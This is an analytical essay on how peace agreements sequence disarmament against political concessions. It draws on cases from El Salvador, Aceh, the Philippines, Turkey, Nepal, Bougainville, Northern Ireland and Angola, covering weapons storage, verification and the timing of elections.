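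### Keeping both sides safe at every stage

A cut that is worthwhile on average may still leave one side open to attack for a few weeks. The United States and the Soviet Union addressed this in the United Nations' *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (1961), better known as the McCloy–Zorin principles after chief negotiators John McCloy and Valerian Zorin. The fifth principle requires negotiators to balance all measures so that no state or group of states can gain a military advantage at any stage. The fourth divides disarmament into stages with time limits. The next stage may begin only after the parties have reviewed the previous one and decided that its measures have been carried out and verified, and that any extra inspection arrangements are ready.

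To illustrate the fifth principle, suppose a force can defend itself if it has at least 70% of its rival's strength. Two sides that both start at 100 can agree to cut to 70, because a side that complies while the other cheats will still have just enough to defend itself. By the same rule, they can then cut to 49, 34 and 24. Each cut is 70% as large as the previous one, which also satisfies the minimum ratio of 0.53 in the earlier example.

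Equal percentage cuts do not keep unequal sides safe. If one side starts at 100 and the other at 80, a 30% cut would take the smaller force to 56, too few to hold off a rival that stayed at 100. A safe first stage would take both to 70, so the larger side would give up 30 and the smaller 10. Stronger parties tend to dislike such terms, and the principles do not specify how to measure a balance. The two governments never concluded the general disarmament treaty that the principles were meant to guide.

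### The step that gradualism cannot remove

Now suppose that a force below 20 cannot defend itself against anyone, perhaps because it could not guard its own camps. The next cut in the military example, the fifth, takes both sides from 24 to 17, which is below this minimum. The two sides could make a smaller cut and stop at exactly 20, but any further cut would take them below it.

Walter objects to gradual plans because the parties to a civil war can postpone disarmament, or carry it out slowly and reciprocally, but can never avoid it. If there is a threshold below which a party cannot defend itself alone, its opponent can wait until the party crosses it and then attack. Walter expects parties that understand this to refuse to comply at all, or to back out at the first sign of cheating.

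The unravelling argument strengthens the objection. If both sides know they will refuse the fifth cut, the fourth becomes the last, and the incentive to make any cuts disappears. A danger five rounds away can therefore block a first step that is safe in itself. Negotiators rarely reason so far ahead and may not agree on where the floor is, so some cuts could still happen, but a plan that relies on the parties not foreseeing how it ends is a poor basis for a settlement.

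Both sides could avoid a last step by keeping enough forces to defend themselves and making ever smaller cuts towards that floor. If the floor were 20, they could go from 100 to 76, 59, 47, 39 and so on, with each cut 70% of the one before, and never reach it. This suits states, and the McCloy–Zorin principles allowed each state to keep the non-nuclear forces it needed for internal order. It is much harder in a civil war, where the usual aim is a single national army.

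Another way is to attach a continuing benefit to compliance, so that a party still has something to lose after the last cut. In the example, the fifth cut is about 7 units, and skipping it would save each side about 7 per period. With d at 0.95, a benefit worth about 8 per period would outweigh this saving if it began in the next round and lasted only as long as the party complied. The benefit might be foreign aid, a share of public revenue or army salaries. One such benefit would prevent the unravelling, because there would no longer be a last step without a reward. It would not protect a side below the floor from being overrun, and the chance to seize the revenue might even encourage an attack. The benefit works best if someone outside the country controls it and can cut it off after an attack.

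Outside protection, the remedy Walter favours, deals with the floor directly. The McCloy–Zorin principles also provided for it, through an international peace force with soldiers supplied by UN member states. In the example, the outsiders would have to make up the difference between what each side has left and the 20 it needs. This gap is only 3 after the fifth cut, but rises to 8 after the sixth and to the full 20 once both sides have disarmed completely.

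## Exchanging weapons for troop withdrawals, land and legal rights

A government that intends to keep its army will not give up a weapon for every one a rebel movement surrenders. It makes other concessions in exchange, and negotiators tie these to disarmament through linkage clauses, which require one side to take a step when the other completes a step of a different kind. If one side is late, the other can suspend its own part.

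Exchanging weapons for land is harder to balance than equal arms cuts because rifles and hectares have no common unit. The parties have to bargain over the exchange rate and then agree on who decides whether a step is complete. Timing is also harder to match, because a unit can hand in its rifles in a day while a land transfer may take years.

### Fighters for land in El Salvador

El Salvador's government and the FMLN rebels signed their peace agreement on 16 January 1992. The FMLN was to demobilize in five equal groups. Over the same months, the government was to shrink and purge its army, let the FMLN become a legal political party and arrange land for its former fighters. A UN mission, ONUSAL, checked that both sides complied. According to Peace Accords Matrix's *Demobilization*, part of a University of Notre Dame database on how parties carry out peace agreements, 8,552 of the FMLN's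 15,009 members were combatants, so each group had about 1,700 fighters.

| Part of the FMLN | Due under the calendar then in force | Demobilized | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20% | 1 May 1992 | 30 June | Government had not prepared for the fighters' return, according to the FMLN |
| Second 20% | 31 July | September | No land, credit or scholarships for the first group |
| Third 20% | Early October | 31 October | No dates for starting land transfers |
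| Last 40% | October | By mid-December | Knock-on effect of the October suspension |

After the FMLN missed the first date, the two sides negotiated a new calendar with duties for both. The FMLN would start demobilizing by 30 June and finish by 31 October. Peace Accords Matrix's *Detailed Implementation Timeline* lists what the government had to do by 30 June, including introducing bills to abolish two security forces and to legalize the FMLN as a party. A national commission also had to finish checking the FMLN's inventories of land by then. The first fighters demobilized on 30 June, the last day allowed.

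Envío's *More Stops and Starts* (1992) reported that the government had given the first group of demobilized FMLN fighters papers recognizing them as former combatants but no land, farm credit or scholarships. Many returned to the camps they had just left. The FMLN kept its second group in the camps past the July deadline and released it in September.

The army's side of the exchange was hard to measure. The army dissolved an elite battalion, the Ramón Belloso, but Envío noted that it transferred most of the men to other garrisons. This reduced the number of battalions but did little to reduce the number of soldiers.

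By the start of October, 40% of the FMLN had demobilized, but Envío reported that no former combatant held title to any land. The FMLN had suspended the process on 30 September and said it would not resume without new dates for the land transfers. In late October the army suspended its own reductions in response, leaving each side waiting for the other. The country's vice-president accused the FMLN of preparing an offensive like the one it had launched in 1989.

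The settlement survived, partly because the FMLN had named a condition the government could meet. The FMLN also still had 60% of its fighters, so it could wait without fearing an attack. Both sides promised the United Nations not to return to arms, and the head of ONUSAL announced this publicly on 20 October. Three days later the UN proposed its third revision of the calendar that year. The FMLN demobilized the third group on 31 October, and the parties set 15 December as the new completion date.

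The ceasefire held throughout. Peace Accords Matrix's *Chapultepec Peace Agreement* records a single close call, when the government responded to a land dispute in late October by sending police who had recently been soldiers. ONUSAL and the Archbishop of San Salvador intervened before it escalated. A pause of this kind leaves the ceasefire and the monitors in place and has a stated condition for ending, whereas in a collapse fighters leave the camps with their weapons. Mediators who can carry messages and suggest dates are most useful in the first days, when a pause and a collapse can look alike.

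The FMLN also protected itself, less visibly, by handing in its worst weapons first. The UN Secretary-General reported in November 1992 that most of the weapons from the first group of fighters were in poor condition, those from the second in reasonable condition and those from the third in good condition. So when 40% of the fighters had demobilized, the FMLN had given up well under 40% of its useful weapons. This made its early steps safer but weaker evidence of good faith.

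By 17 December, 8,876 combatants and 3,486 disabled members had demobilized, and ONUSAL confirmed on 23 December that the process was complete. But in May 1993 an explosion in Managua, Nicaragua, exposed a large FMLN arsenal. Peace Accords Matrix notes that ONUSAL had repeatedly doubted the FMLN's weapons inventories. Searches after the explosion uncovered 114 caches inside and outside El Salvador. The FMLN missed a 45-day deadline for destroying them, blaming logistics, and ONUSAL verified the destruction on 18 August.

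A suspension could no longer do much about this violation, because the FMLN had no fighters left to demobilize and the army had already made its cuts. The FMLN probably cooperated because it had become a legal party and did not want to lose that status. ONUSAL had been able to count the fighters, so its December certificate was roughly right about them, but it was badly wrong about the weapons.

### Weapons for soldiers in Aceh

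Indonesia and the Free Aceh Movement (GAM) chose an exchange that both sides could carry out quickly. Under the memorandum they signed in Helsinki on 15 August 2005, GAM would hand over 840 weapons in four phases by the end of the year, and the government would withdraw its reinforcements from Aceh over the same four phases. At most 14,700 soldiers and 9,100 police would remain, according to AsiaNews' *Aceh rebels hand in their weapons*.

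The first phase required 210 weapons, a quarter of the total. The table compares this phase with an average for the later phases, calculated from the final totals reported by BICC, a peace research centre in Bonn.

| | First phase (September) | Average for each later phase (October to December) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons due | 210 | 210 | 840 |
| Soldiers withdrawn | About 6,000 | About 6,600 | 25,890 |
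| Police withdrawn | About 1,300 | About 1,500 | 5,791 |

Under the memorandum, troops were to leave immediately after monitors had verified each phase's weapons. An army spokesman told reporters that soldiers would leave their posts on 18 September "because we want to see the decommissioning process first", and Asharq Al-Awsat reported officials as saying that the withdrawal would keep pace with decommissioning. *First phase of Aceh pact completed* (Gelling, 2005) describes the last soldiers of that phase leaving by ship on 25 September. GAM therefore moved first, but it risked only a quarter of its declared weapons and waited little more than a week for the government to complete that phase's withdrawal.

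Over the whole process, about 31 soldiers left for every weapon GAM handed over. The parties didn't have to defend that ratio as a measure of military strength, because they matched percentages of two totals they had already agreed on. This is a convenient way to equate unlike things, and it moves the hard bargaining to the totals. It also obscures how unequal the outcome was, since after the fourth phase GAM had no declared weapons and the government still had 14,700 soldiers in the province.

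The figure of 840 weapons was also a declared one, and would mean one weapon for every twelve of GAM's roughly 10,000 fighters. It is better understood as a number both sides could accept than as a count of what GAM owned. Accepting it let the process finish on time but left unknown how many weapons remained.

The Aceh Monitoring Mission, which the European Union led with Southeast Asian partners, inspected each weapon and decided whether it counted toward GAM's quota. On one day in December, TerraDaily reported, it accepted 47 of the 51 weapons that GAM brought in. Peace Accords Matrix puts the total handed over at 1,011, and by that count the monitors rejected about one in six. If the monitors had been unable to reject weapons, GAM could have met its quota with the kind of scrap the FMLN first handed in, and the government would have had grounds not to withdraw its soldiers. The inspections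 also protected GAM, because the government could not deny receiving a weapon that the monitors had accepted.

The monitors destroyed the weapons immediately and in public. Reuters' *Last rebel guns destroyed in Indonesia's Aceh* (2005) describes an Indonesian general, a former rebel commander and the head of the mission using circular saws to cut up the last of them. The final reinforcements then left.

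Aceh is the clearest example of a matched exchange, though it had advantages that are hard to copy. A tsunami had devastated the province the previous December, giving both sides a strong reason to settle. The slow political concessions were also not part of the four phases. GAM had dropped its demand for independence in return for self-government and the right to form a local party, but parliament passed the law on Aceh's government only in July 2006, more than three months after the memorandum's deadline and half a year after GAM had handed over its last declared weapon.

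### Why land falls behind rifles

A rebel commander can order fighters to hand over their weapons, and inspectors can count them the same day. Giving a fighter a farm takes longer because officials need a list of who is eligible, an owner willing to sell, a survey, money for the purchase and a registered title. People may also already live on the land. In El Salvador, a supplementary agreement of 22 December 1992, summarized in PA-X's *Acuerdo Complementario del 22 de Diciembre de 1992*, covered property in the former conflict zones, estates above the constitutional limit of 245 hectares, and the collection of weapons. Both land and weapons were therefore still under negotiation a day before ONUSAL declared the armed conflict over.

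Administrative difficulty only partly explains the delays, because a government has little reason to hurry once the rebels have handed over their rifles. Envío reported in 1992 that the Salvadoran government appeared to have planned training programmes and small plots for its own discharged soldiers while land transfers to the FMLN were held up. This makes lack of capacity alone a less convincing explanation, although missed deadlines look much the same whether a government is overstretched or stalling.

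Suppose rebels hand in their weapons evenly over 5 months and the government transfers land evenly over 15 months. If both start together, the rebels will have received a third of the land when they hand in their last weapons. If the land programme starts 5 months earlier, they will have received two-thirds by then. Stretching disarmament to 15 months would match the two exactly, but the fighters would spend more than a year in camps.

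Negotiators can also split a slow concession, such as land transfer, into smaller steps that somebody can certify. The Salvadoran calendar, for example, set a date for checking the land inventories. But a government can complete the paperwork and stop there, as happened when the first demobilized fighters received identity papers but no farms. A stronger agreement would delay demobilizing the last group of fighters, or handing over the key to their weapons store, until the government had issued a minimum number of land titles.

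Delayed commitments are sometimes still carried out. The Notre Dame researchers give the Salvadoran agreement an implementation score of 95.83 out of 100 after ten years. The FMLN had no army to enforce the later commitments, so pressure from the UN, donors and its own members of parliament presumably helped.

### The last phase in the Philippines

The Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF) fought for decades for a Muslim homeland in the southern Philippines. In 2014 it accepted an autonomous region, the Bangsamoro, and agreed to decommission its fighters in four phases tied to political steps. An international body with a Turkish chair registers the fighters and takes in their weapons. The government also owes a "normalization" package that includes money and livelihoods for former fighters and development for their camps.

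About 26,000 fighters had decommissioned by July 2025, when the MILF suspended the fourth phase. Its leaders complained that the government had not delivered the promised help to those who had already disarmed. The FMLN had made almost the same complaint in 1992, but its main suspension lasted a month, while the MILF's was still unresolved more than a year later. In October 2026, Murcia (2026) reported in *Expert* that around 14,000 fighters had yet to decommission and that the two sides had not concluded the exit agreement, which is meant to close the peace process once all commitments have been met.

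Relations between the two sides have been unusually good during this pause. *MILF, gov't peace office team up for BARMM election security* (Unson, 2026) reported on 31 August 2026 that the MILF and the president's peace office had agreed to work together to keep the 14 September regional election peaceful. Such cooperation makes a return to war less likely, but it may also weaken the pressure to finish the process. Three days later the MILF's armed wing held an assembly, and a former official of that wing accused participants of breaking the election gun ban (Fernandez, 2026, *Ex-MILF military spox questions presence of guns in group’s assembly*). A ceasefire can hold with 14,000 fighters still armed, but other parties then have to campaign alongside one that has its own army.

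President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. met the MILF's leaders in early November, and they agreed to complete the fourth phase before his term ends in June 2028, according to *Complete decommissioning of MILF combatants eyed before Marcos' term ends* (Flores, 2026). A month earlier, the presidential palace had also promised to speed up its own normalization commitments, according to *Completion of MILF decommissioning pushed to advance Bangsamoro peace, says SAP Lagdameo* (2026).

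The deadline gives both sides a reason to act, since neither knows what the next president will want, but it does not settle who moves first. If the MILF waits for livelihoods and the government waits for weapons, most of the work will fall in the last few months, and livelihoods are the hardest part to deliver in that time. Dividing the 14,000 combatants into smaller groups, each demobilizing as the previous one receives its support, would reduce the risk of a last-minute rush, provided the government starts paying now.

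### Laws or weapons first in Turkey

The Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) began fighting the Turkish state in 1984, and the conflict has killed more than 40,000 people. In May 2025, the PKK announced that it would disarm and disband, as its jailed founder, Abdullah Öcalan, had urged. Some of its fighters destroyed their weapons at a ceremony in northern Iraq that July. The PKK wanted legal guarantees before it gave up the rest of its weapons, but the government wanted the weapons first.

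On 10 August 2026, parliament passed a law that seemed to offer a way out, by 468 votes to 88, as Xinhua's *Turkish parliament passes landmark legal framework for PKK disarmament* (2026) reported. The law put the legal promise on the books before disarmament but delayed its effect. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye enacts legal framework for PKK disarmament* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. Security agencies find that the PKK has ceased to exist in practice and has surrendered all its weapons and ammunition.
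2. The National Security Council, which President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan chairs, confirms the finding and the government publishes it.
3. Members have six months to apply for relief.
4. The state defers eligible prosecutions and sentences for five years, or for ten in more serious cases, and revokes the deferral of anyone who commits a new terrorism offence.

A promise in law is harder to abandon quietly than one made in talks, so the government had moved some way towards the PKK. In El Salvador, though, the FMLN could demobilize a fifth of its fighters and see what the government gave in return, whereas under the Turkish law no fighter gets legal relief until all the weapons are surrendered. A fighter who disarms early therefore depends on the slowest unit to disarm and then on a decision by the Council.

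The commanders who would have to order the handover also have the least to gain from it. The law excludes those responsible for intentional killings and offers nothing to Öcalan and senior leaders. The Jerusalem Post's *PKK warns Turkey disarmament process could stall without political reforms* reports that 230 senior figures may have to stay in a safe zone in northern Iraq. Cemil Bayık, one of the commanders, complained in September that the law did not connect giving up weapons with entry into democratic politics. He also asked for constitutional recognition of Kurdish identity and local self-government, which go far beyond the legal status of fighters.

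The government has a reasonable argument for requiring the PKK to dissolve completely before granting relief, as Justice Minister Akın Gürlek insisted in September. If it granted relief in stages, the PKK could send home its ordinary members and keep an experienced core under arms in the mountains. Officials also blame the PKK for the delays, which the speaker of parliament was complaining about in June, before the law existed.

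The Turkish design differs most from Aceh in how disarmament is certified. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye forms four panels to oversee PKK disarmament* (2026) describes a monitoring board of ministers and senior officials. Iraqi and Kurdish regional authorities help check whether the PKK has left 72 positions along the border, but Ankara alone decides whether disarmament is complete. The speaker said in October that no foreign state or international organization needed to monitor the process, although Turkish diplomats have chaired the decommissioning body in the Philippines. An outside certifier would stop the government from withholding confirmation to extract more concessions. It would also make a refusal to certify more believable if the PKK had kept weapons.

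The timetable soon slipped. Before the vote, Gerçek Gündem's *'Terörsüz Türkiye'de Kritik Eşik! Takvim Netleşti; Örgüte 2 Ay Süre* (2026) reported a plan to finish disarmament by the end of September and apply the law from October. About 3,800 PKK members at 18 camps were to hand in their weapons. By mid-October the PKK had evacuated several camps, according to *PKK takes small step but terror-free Türkiye still in progress* (Durmuş, 2026). At the end of October, Meral Danış Beştaş, a politician from the pro-Kurdish DEM Party, spoke of a serious blockage. Kısa Dalga's *Süreçte silahsızlanma ve hukuki güvence düğümü* (2026) says Ankara was waiting for confirmation that the PKK had surrendered every weapon, while the PKK's leaders wanted political guarantees and better conditions for Öcalan. In mid-November the movement's leadership blamed the government for failing to reciprocate, according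 to *حركة التحرر الكردستانية* (2026) from the pro-Kurdish news agency ANHA.

The 18 camps would make natural batches of about 210 people each. The state could verify one camp, defer its members' prosecutions and then move on to the next, leaving legal relief for the most experienced units until last. This would require parliament to amend the law and would not satisfy the PKK's wider political demands, but it would let both sides test each other at much lower risk.

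The National Security Council did not confirm disarmament at its meeting on 26 November, as Bianet's *MGK "teyit, tespit" yapmadı, bildiri her zamanki gibi* (2026) reported, although press leaks had suggested that it would. The law sets no deadline for the council to decide. Until it confirms disarmament, PKK members who have handed in their rifles cannot use the law to return home.

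## Storing weapons under shared control

Turkey's law requires the PKK to surrender every weapon before any member gets legal relief. Where the parties will not accept that much risk, negotiators sometimes settle for storing weapons instead. Fighters put their weapons in a guarded site that outsiders monitor, but the group still owns them. This gives its enemy some warning of a return to war and lets the group take the weapons back if the agreement fails.

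People often call these arrangements "dual-key", which strictly means that two parties each hold a key and neither can open the store alone. Some of the best-known cases did not work that way.

| Store | Who could open it | Role of outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Nepal, Maoist weapons | The Maoist camp commander alone | UN monitors lived beside it |
| Nepal, army weapons | The army alone | UN monitors watched it |
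| Bougainville, Papua New Guinea | The local commander and the UN together | The UN held the second key |
| Serb-held areas of Croatia | Local Serb forces and the UN together | The UN shared control of a double lock |
| Northern Ireland | The IRA alone | Two inspectors visited at intervals |

### One lock and one key in Nepal

Nepal's Maoists fought the government from 1996 to 2006. PA-X's *Agreement on the Monitoring of Arms and Armies* (2006), which the two sides signed on 8 December, set the terms for confining both armies. Maoist fighters would live in seven main camps, each with three satellite camps no more than about two hours' drive away. They would stay under their own commanders, and the government would feed them. All their weapons would be stored at the main camps, except for 30 that guards could keep at each main camp and 15 at each satellite.

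The UN supplied a single lock for each storage container, and the Maoist camp commander held the key. The commander could open the door without anyone's permission, but not secretly, because a camera watched the site day and night and a device on the door recorded each opening. Opening the door would also set off sirens in the UN office and the commander's office, unless someone had first switched off the alarm for an inspection. Monitors could inspect without warning if a Maoist representative was present.

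The army had to store an equal number of weapons under the same kind of lock. The agreement vaguely assigns the key to that lock to "the concerned party", but according to a November 2006 report carried by RAOnline, each side's commanders would control the single lock on their own side's weapons. The UN therefore held no key to either store, and neither side held a key to the other's.

The two sides locked up equal numbers of weapons, but these were a much smaller share of the army's weapons than of the Maoists'. UN News' *Completing registration of Nepal Army weapons, UN ends first phase of process* reports that the army locked up 2,855 weapons at one barracks. That was roughly 3% of its weapons, assuming one for each of its about 96,000 soldiers. The army's more important concession was to stay in barracks except for duties such as guarding borders, banks and airports. The Maoists had locked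 up most of their declared weapons, so they had good reason to insist on keeping the key.

The security equipment arrived after the rifles. On 23 February 2007, Ian Martin, head of the UN mission, reported that the cameras and alarms were working at only one of the seven sites (Martin 2007, *Statement of Ian Martin, Special Representative of the United Nations Secretary-General*). At the others, the monitors who lived next to the containers were the main safeguard.

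Storing the weapons was still enough for power-sharing to begin. The other parties had made Maoist entry into the interim parliament and government conditional on progress with arms and fighters, according to a United Nations report (2007). They admitted the Maoists to the government that April, only after monitors were watching the weapons, though the Maoists still owned them.

### What the UN counted

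The UN registered 3,475 Maoist weapons. UN News' *UN starts registering Nepalese army weapons under latest phase of peace deal* divides them into 2,855 in storage, 524 with camp guards and 96 kept for the security of Maoist leaders. Martin said the UN would never be able to state whether these were all the weapons the Maoists had. One useful check was the army's list of 3,430 weapons that the security forces had lost during the war. The types on the list closely matched those in the camps. But the camps also held AK-47s, which the state forces did not stock, so the Maoists must have had at least one other source.

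Counting people was more troublesome. More than 32,000 had registered in the camps, and the UN then held interviews to establish who had joined before 25 May 2006 and who had been an adult on that date. According to RAOnline, 19,602 people qualified, 8,640 never came to their interviews, and 4,008 failed, including 2,973 who had been under 18.

In May 2009 a Kathmandu television station broadcast a video of the Maoist leader, Pushpa Kamal Dahal, speaking to fighters in one of the camps. He told them their army's true strength had been between 7,000 and 8,000, according to Nepalnews' *Video shows Dahal admitting real strength of PLA not more than 8,000* (2009). The party had claimed 35,000. Maoist politicians confirmed the video was authentic. According to The Himalayan Times' *THT 10 YEARS AGO* (2009), Dahal, who had just resigned as prime minister, dismissed it as 18 months old and irrelevant.

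If Dahal's figure was right, at least 11,600 of the people the UN had verified did not belong to the wartime army. Before registration began, a UN team had seen barely 200 fighters at each proposed camp, and the Maoists were said to be recruiting students and unemployed people to raise their numbers, Pun reported in *peep eye*. The interviewers could identify some of these recruits by their age, but they accepted Maoist-issued identity cards as one proof of service. When a victims' group demanded a recount, a UN official replied that the mission had used criteria the parties had agreed on and would need their consensus to start again, according to The Himalayan Times' *Maoist victims cry for fresh PLA count* (2009).

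The inflated total did limited damage to the storage scheme because recruits without rifles added little to the military danger, though they gave the Maoists more people to bargain over when the parties discussed places in the security forces. The lower figure of 8,000 fighters also makes the weapons count more believable, since it implies one weapon for every two or three people. A force of 19,602 would have had one for every five or six, which suggests large hidden stocks.

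### How much protection a lock gives

A lock gives the other side warning of re-arming and delays it a little, but does not reduce the number of weapons or fighters. Whether the warning and delay are enough depends on how quickly each side can attack or prepare a defence.

Suppose rebels need six hours to open their containers, hand out rifles and take up positions. A government garrison needs six hours to prepare to defend itself, but it can set out to attack immediately because most of its weapons are not in storage. Monitors notice either side's first move at once and take two hours to warn the other.

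| | Camp and garrison 12 hours apart | Camp and garrison 1 hour apart |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the garrison gets if the rebels attack | 16 hours | 5 hours |
| Notice the rebels get if the garrison attacks | 10 hours | None |

Both sides have the six hours they need if they are 12 hours apart, but neither does if they are one hour apart, and the rebels would then be under attack before the warning reached them. Distance and fast reporting therefore matter more than the strength of the lock. A stronger lock could even make the rebels less safe, because if they took 12 hours to recover and distribute their rifles, ten hours' notice would no longer be enough.

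The layout of Nepal's camps created some of these problems. Fighters in the satellite camps could be two hours' drive from their weapons, and nearly all the weapons were in seven places the army knew. An army planning a surprise attack would have attacked the containers first. The guards at a main camp had 30 rifles, enough to keep out thieves but not to hold off a battalion for long.

Storage also becomes harder to reverse over time, even if nobody touches the container. By February 2007 some Maoist fighters had left or threatened to leave the camps, and their commanders said they needed work and lodging. Martin called this a clear breach of the agreement. The departures meant that a commander might eventually have a full container of weapons but too few fighters to use them.

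For a while, though, the ability to retrieve stored weapons can support cooperation. Lockwood and Thomas find that cheating is easier to punish when disarmament is slightly reversible. This result fits storage quite well, as long as the victim has enough time to reach the weapons.

### Bougainville's second lock

Bougainville, an island region of Papua New Guinea, had a dual-key system. The 2001 peace agreement, quoted in Peace Accords Matrix's *Disarmament*, set out three stages. Fighters first gave their weapons to local commanders, who kept them in sealed containers. The weapons then went into containers with two locks; the commander held one key and the UN observers held the other. In the last stage, the parties would decide what to do with the weapons.

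After several thefts from the first-stage containers, the organizers began double-locking those too. A determined group can still cut through two locks, but the second lock stops a commander from quietly taking out a few rifles for friends. Cameras and sirens served much the same purpose in Nepal, but round-the-clock monitoring would have been hard to arrange in Bougainville, where many small containers were scattered among villages.

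The agreement also gave the rebels strong, lasting legal protection in return for storing their weapons, a step they could still undo. Constitutional changes granting Bougainville autonomy and guaranteeing a later referendum that would include the option of independence took effect only after the UN certified, in July 2003, that the weapons were under double lock. The rebels did not have to destroy any weapons before then. Papua New Guinea's representative explained at the UN Security Council's *4805th meeting* (2003) that the new arrangements could be changed only if two-thirds of the national parliament's members agreed and Bougainville's legislature also supported the change.

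The Bougainville Revolutionary Army, the main separatist force, still preferred to keep the weapons in storage, while the government and a rival armed group wanted them destroyed. The agreement gave the parties four and a half months to decide. By May 2005, the UN reported that 1,896 of the 2,016 stored weapons had been destroyed, along with 155 others. A faction led by Francis Ona had never joined the process and kept its weapons.

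### The IRA's inspected dumps

In Northern Ireland, the parties reached a political settlement in the 1998 Good Friday Agreement, but the Irish Republican Army (IRA) kept its weapons. The journal *per Concordiam* explains that the IRA wanted to see whether the agreement would last, and that its weapons were its best bargaining tool. Handing them over would also have looked like surrender.

In May 2000 the IRA offered to let outsiders inspect some of its arms dumps. The inspectors were Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, and Cyril Ramaphosa, who had helped negotiate the end of apartheid in South Africa. In *Report on the First Inspection of IRA Weapons Dumps*, Ahtisaari and Ramaphosa (2000) said they had seen a substantial amount of weapons and explosives and had made sure that these "cannot be used without our detection", but they did not explain how they had done so.

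The IRA dump inspections were a much weaker safeguard than Nepal's sirens. According to *Report on the Third Inspection of IRA Weapons Dumps* (Ahtisaari and Ramaphosa, 2001), the inspectors returned in October 2000, but foot-and-mouth disease delayed their next visit until May 2001. Unless they had left a remote alarm, they might not have learned of a removal for seven months. They also visited only a small part of the arsenal. The Irish Times' *A major departure in thinking for IRA* mentions two inspected dumps and a network of bunkers across the Republic of Ireland.

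The inspections did little to restrict what the IRA could do, but they showed that its leaders would let outsiders see weapons they had always hidden and would leave them untouched. David Trimble, the leader of the largest unionist party, accepted the inspections as an immediate confidence-building measure. The Irish Times' *Inspections of dumps are not final answer says Trimble* reported that he insisted they were not a permanent solution and asked for a timetable for putting the weapons beyond use.

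The IRA put a first batch of weapons beyond use in October 2001, and the inspectors ended their work. The IRA did not finish disarming until September 2005, more than seven years after the political agreement. A separate international commission under the Canadian general John de Chastelain certified the result. In CAIN's *Transcript of Press Conference given by the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* (2005), de Chastelain says that two of its members handled every weapon and compared the total with ranges estimated by the security forces. Much of the ammunition was loose and of many sizes, which suggested that the IRA had gathered it from individuals and small caches as well as its main stores. De Chastelain believed the IRA had handed over everything but admitted that nobody could know for certain.

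The general also pointed out that a group wanting to return to violence could make explosives from fertilizer and sugar. A former IRA member told per Concordiam that getting more weapons had never been difficult. Storing or destroying the IRA's weapons could not have done much to stop it from re-arming, so the long peace is better evidence of its leaders' intentions than of the strength of the controls.

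### Getting out of storage

Storage can continue long after it has served its original purpose. The UN mission in Nepal was supposed to last a year and help make an election possible. The election took place in 2008, but the parties could not agree on the future of the fighters, and the mission's mandate was extended seven times. At the UN Security Council's *6465th meeting* (2011), the mission's last head, Karin Landgren, called the monitoring "strikingly successful" and gave much of the credit to the armies' self-discipline and to a joint committee of the UN and both armies, which had met 134 times to settle disputes.

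That meeting took place on 5 January 2011, ten days before the mission was due to leave, and nobody had agreed on a replacement. The government wanted a committee of Nepali politicians to supervise the Maoists and wanted monitoring of its own army to end. The Maoists rejected this. The UN could not settle the matter by keeping or transferring the weapons, because they belonged to the parties, so it could only threaten to remove its cameras.

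UN News Service's *Nepal* (2011) reported that the two sides reached a deal the night before the mission's final day. According to AsiaNews (2011), the new monitoring team had 64 members, 16 from each armed force. In April 2012 the Nepal Army took over the camps and the stored weapons, and some of the fighters later joined the army. The Maoists would have regarded such a handover as surrender in 2006, but by 2012 one of their leaders, Baburam Bhattarai, was prime minister, so they had political power to protect them when they lost control of the weapons.

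### When storage works

Storage works best when a group has few weapons, cannot easily get more and trusts the monitors. Nepal came close to meeting these conditions. The Maoists had apparently taken most of their weapons from state forces, so the ceasefire cut off their main supply. Both armies also used the joint committee to settle complaints. Locking up a group's weapons reassures its enemies much less if the group can buy a new arsenal in a month, and they then have to rely more on what they can learn about its intentions.

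Even a true dual-key system can fail if the outsiders who share control cannot prevent an attack. Under a UN plan, Serb forces in parts of Croatia had put weapons in double-locked stores, and UN troops were meant to protect the people living there. The Croatian army attacked on 22 January 1993. The Serbs broke into several stores and took back their weapons, including heavy ones, according to the United Nations' *Former Yugoslavia* (1996). This let them rearm, but the UN then had to persuade them to return the weapons while Croatian troops still held the ground they had taken. The Serbs refused to discuss it until those troops withdrew.

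The UN barely controlled the weapons at some of its "collection" sites around Sarajevo in 1994. The Los Angeles Times' *Above Sarajevo, Control of Arms Far From Clear* describes one where a howitzer stood hitched to a Bosnian Serb army truck and the local Serb commander kept the truck's keys. That August, Bosnian Serb forces seized a tank and other heavy weapons from a UN-guarded site in the suburb of Ilidža. NATO aircraft struck a Serb weapon the same day, and by the next afternoon the Serbs had returned everything, the Croatian news agency Hina reported.

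## Holding elections before or after demobilization

A country can vote while both of its wartime armies still exist if their weapons are in storage, as Nepal did in 2008, but the loser can then use its army to reject the result. If both sides demobilize first, the loser will find it harder to return to war but will also have less protection from the winner. Angola voted in 1992 while its rebels still had most of their troops, and it was back at war within weeks. Mozambique put off its election by a year, until most soldiers had gone home, and avoided another war.

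### Angola votes on schedule

Angola's MPLA government had been fighting UNITA, the rebel movement led by Jonas Savimbi, since independence in 1975. In May 1991 the two sides signed the Bicesse Accords, sponsored by Portugal, the United States and the Soviet Union. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Angola and Peace*, the accords required an immediate ceasefire and the assembly of both armies at supervised points, followed by elections between September and November 1992. Each side would supply half of a new army of 40,000. Peace Accords Matrix's *Detailed Timeline* adds that troops had to reach the assembly areas by 1 August 1991 and that the new army had to be complete by election day.

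In a letter reproduced in *Peace Accords for Angola* (1991), the government asked the United Nations to keep observers in the country until the elections. The UN mission had 350 military observers and 126 police, or about one military observer for every 470 soldiers on the two sides. It could count troops and weapons but could not make anyone comply.

Both armies missed the August deadline. On 22 October 1991, about 59% of the government's 115,640 soldiers and 54% of UNITA's 49,800 had assembled, according to the Peace Accords Matrix. The government's army then began to disperse, while UNITA gathered its fighters and kept them in camp. By 1 August 1992, 85% of UNITA's troops were in the assembly areas, compared with 37% of the government's.

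By 2 September, four weeks before the vote, the government had demobilized 54,737 soldiers and UNITA only 7,257. The UN put these at 45% and 24% of the two forces. But the 24% implies that UNITA had only about 30,000 troops, perhaps because it leaves out fighters due to join the new army. UNITA had demobilized less than 15% of the 49,800 troops it had the year before. The new army was only 19% assembled, and both sides still held large stocks of weapons. Even so, they formally dissolved their armies in the last days before the vote.

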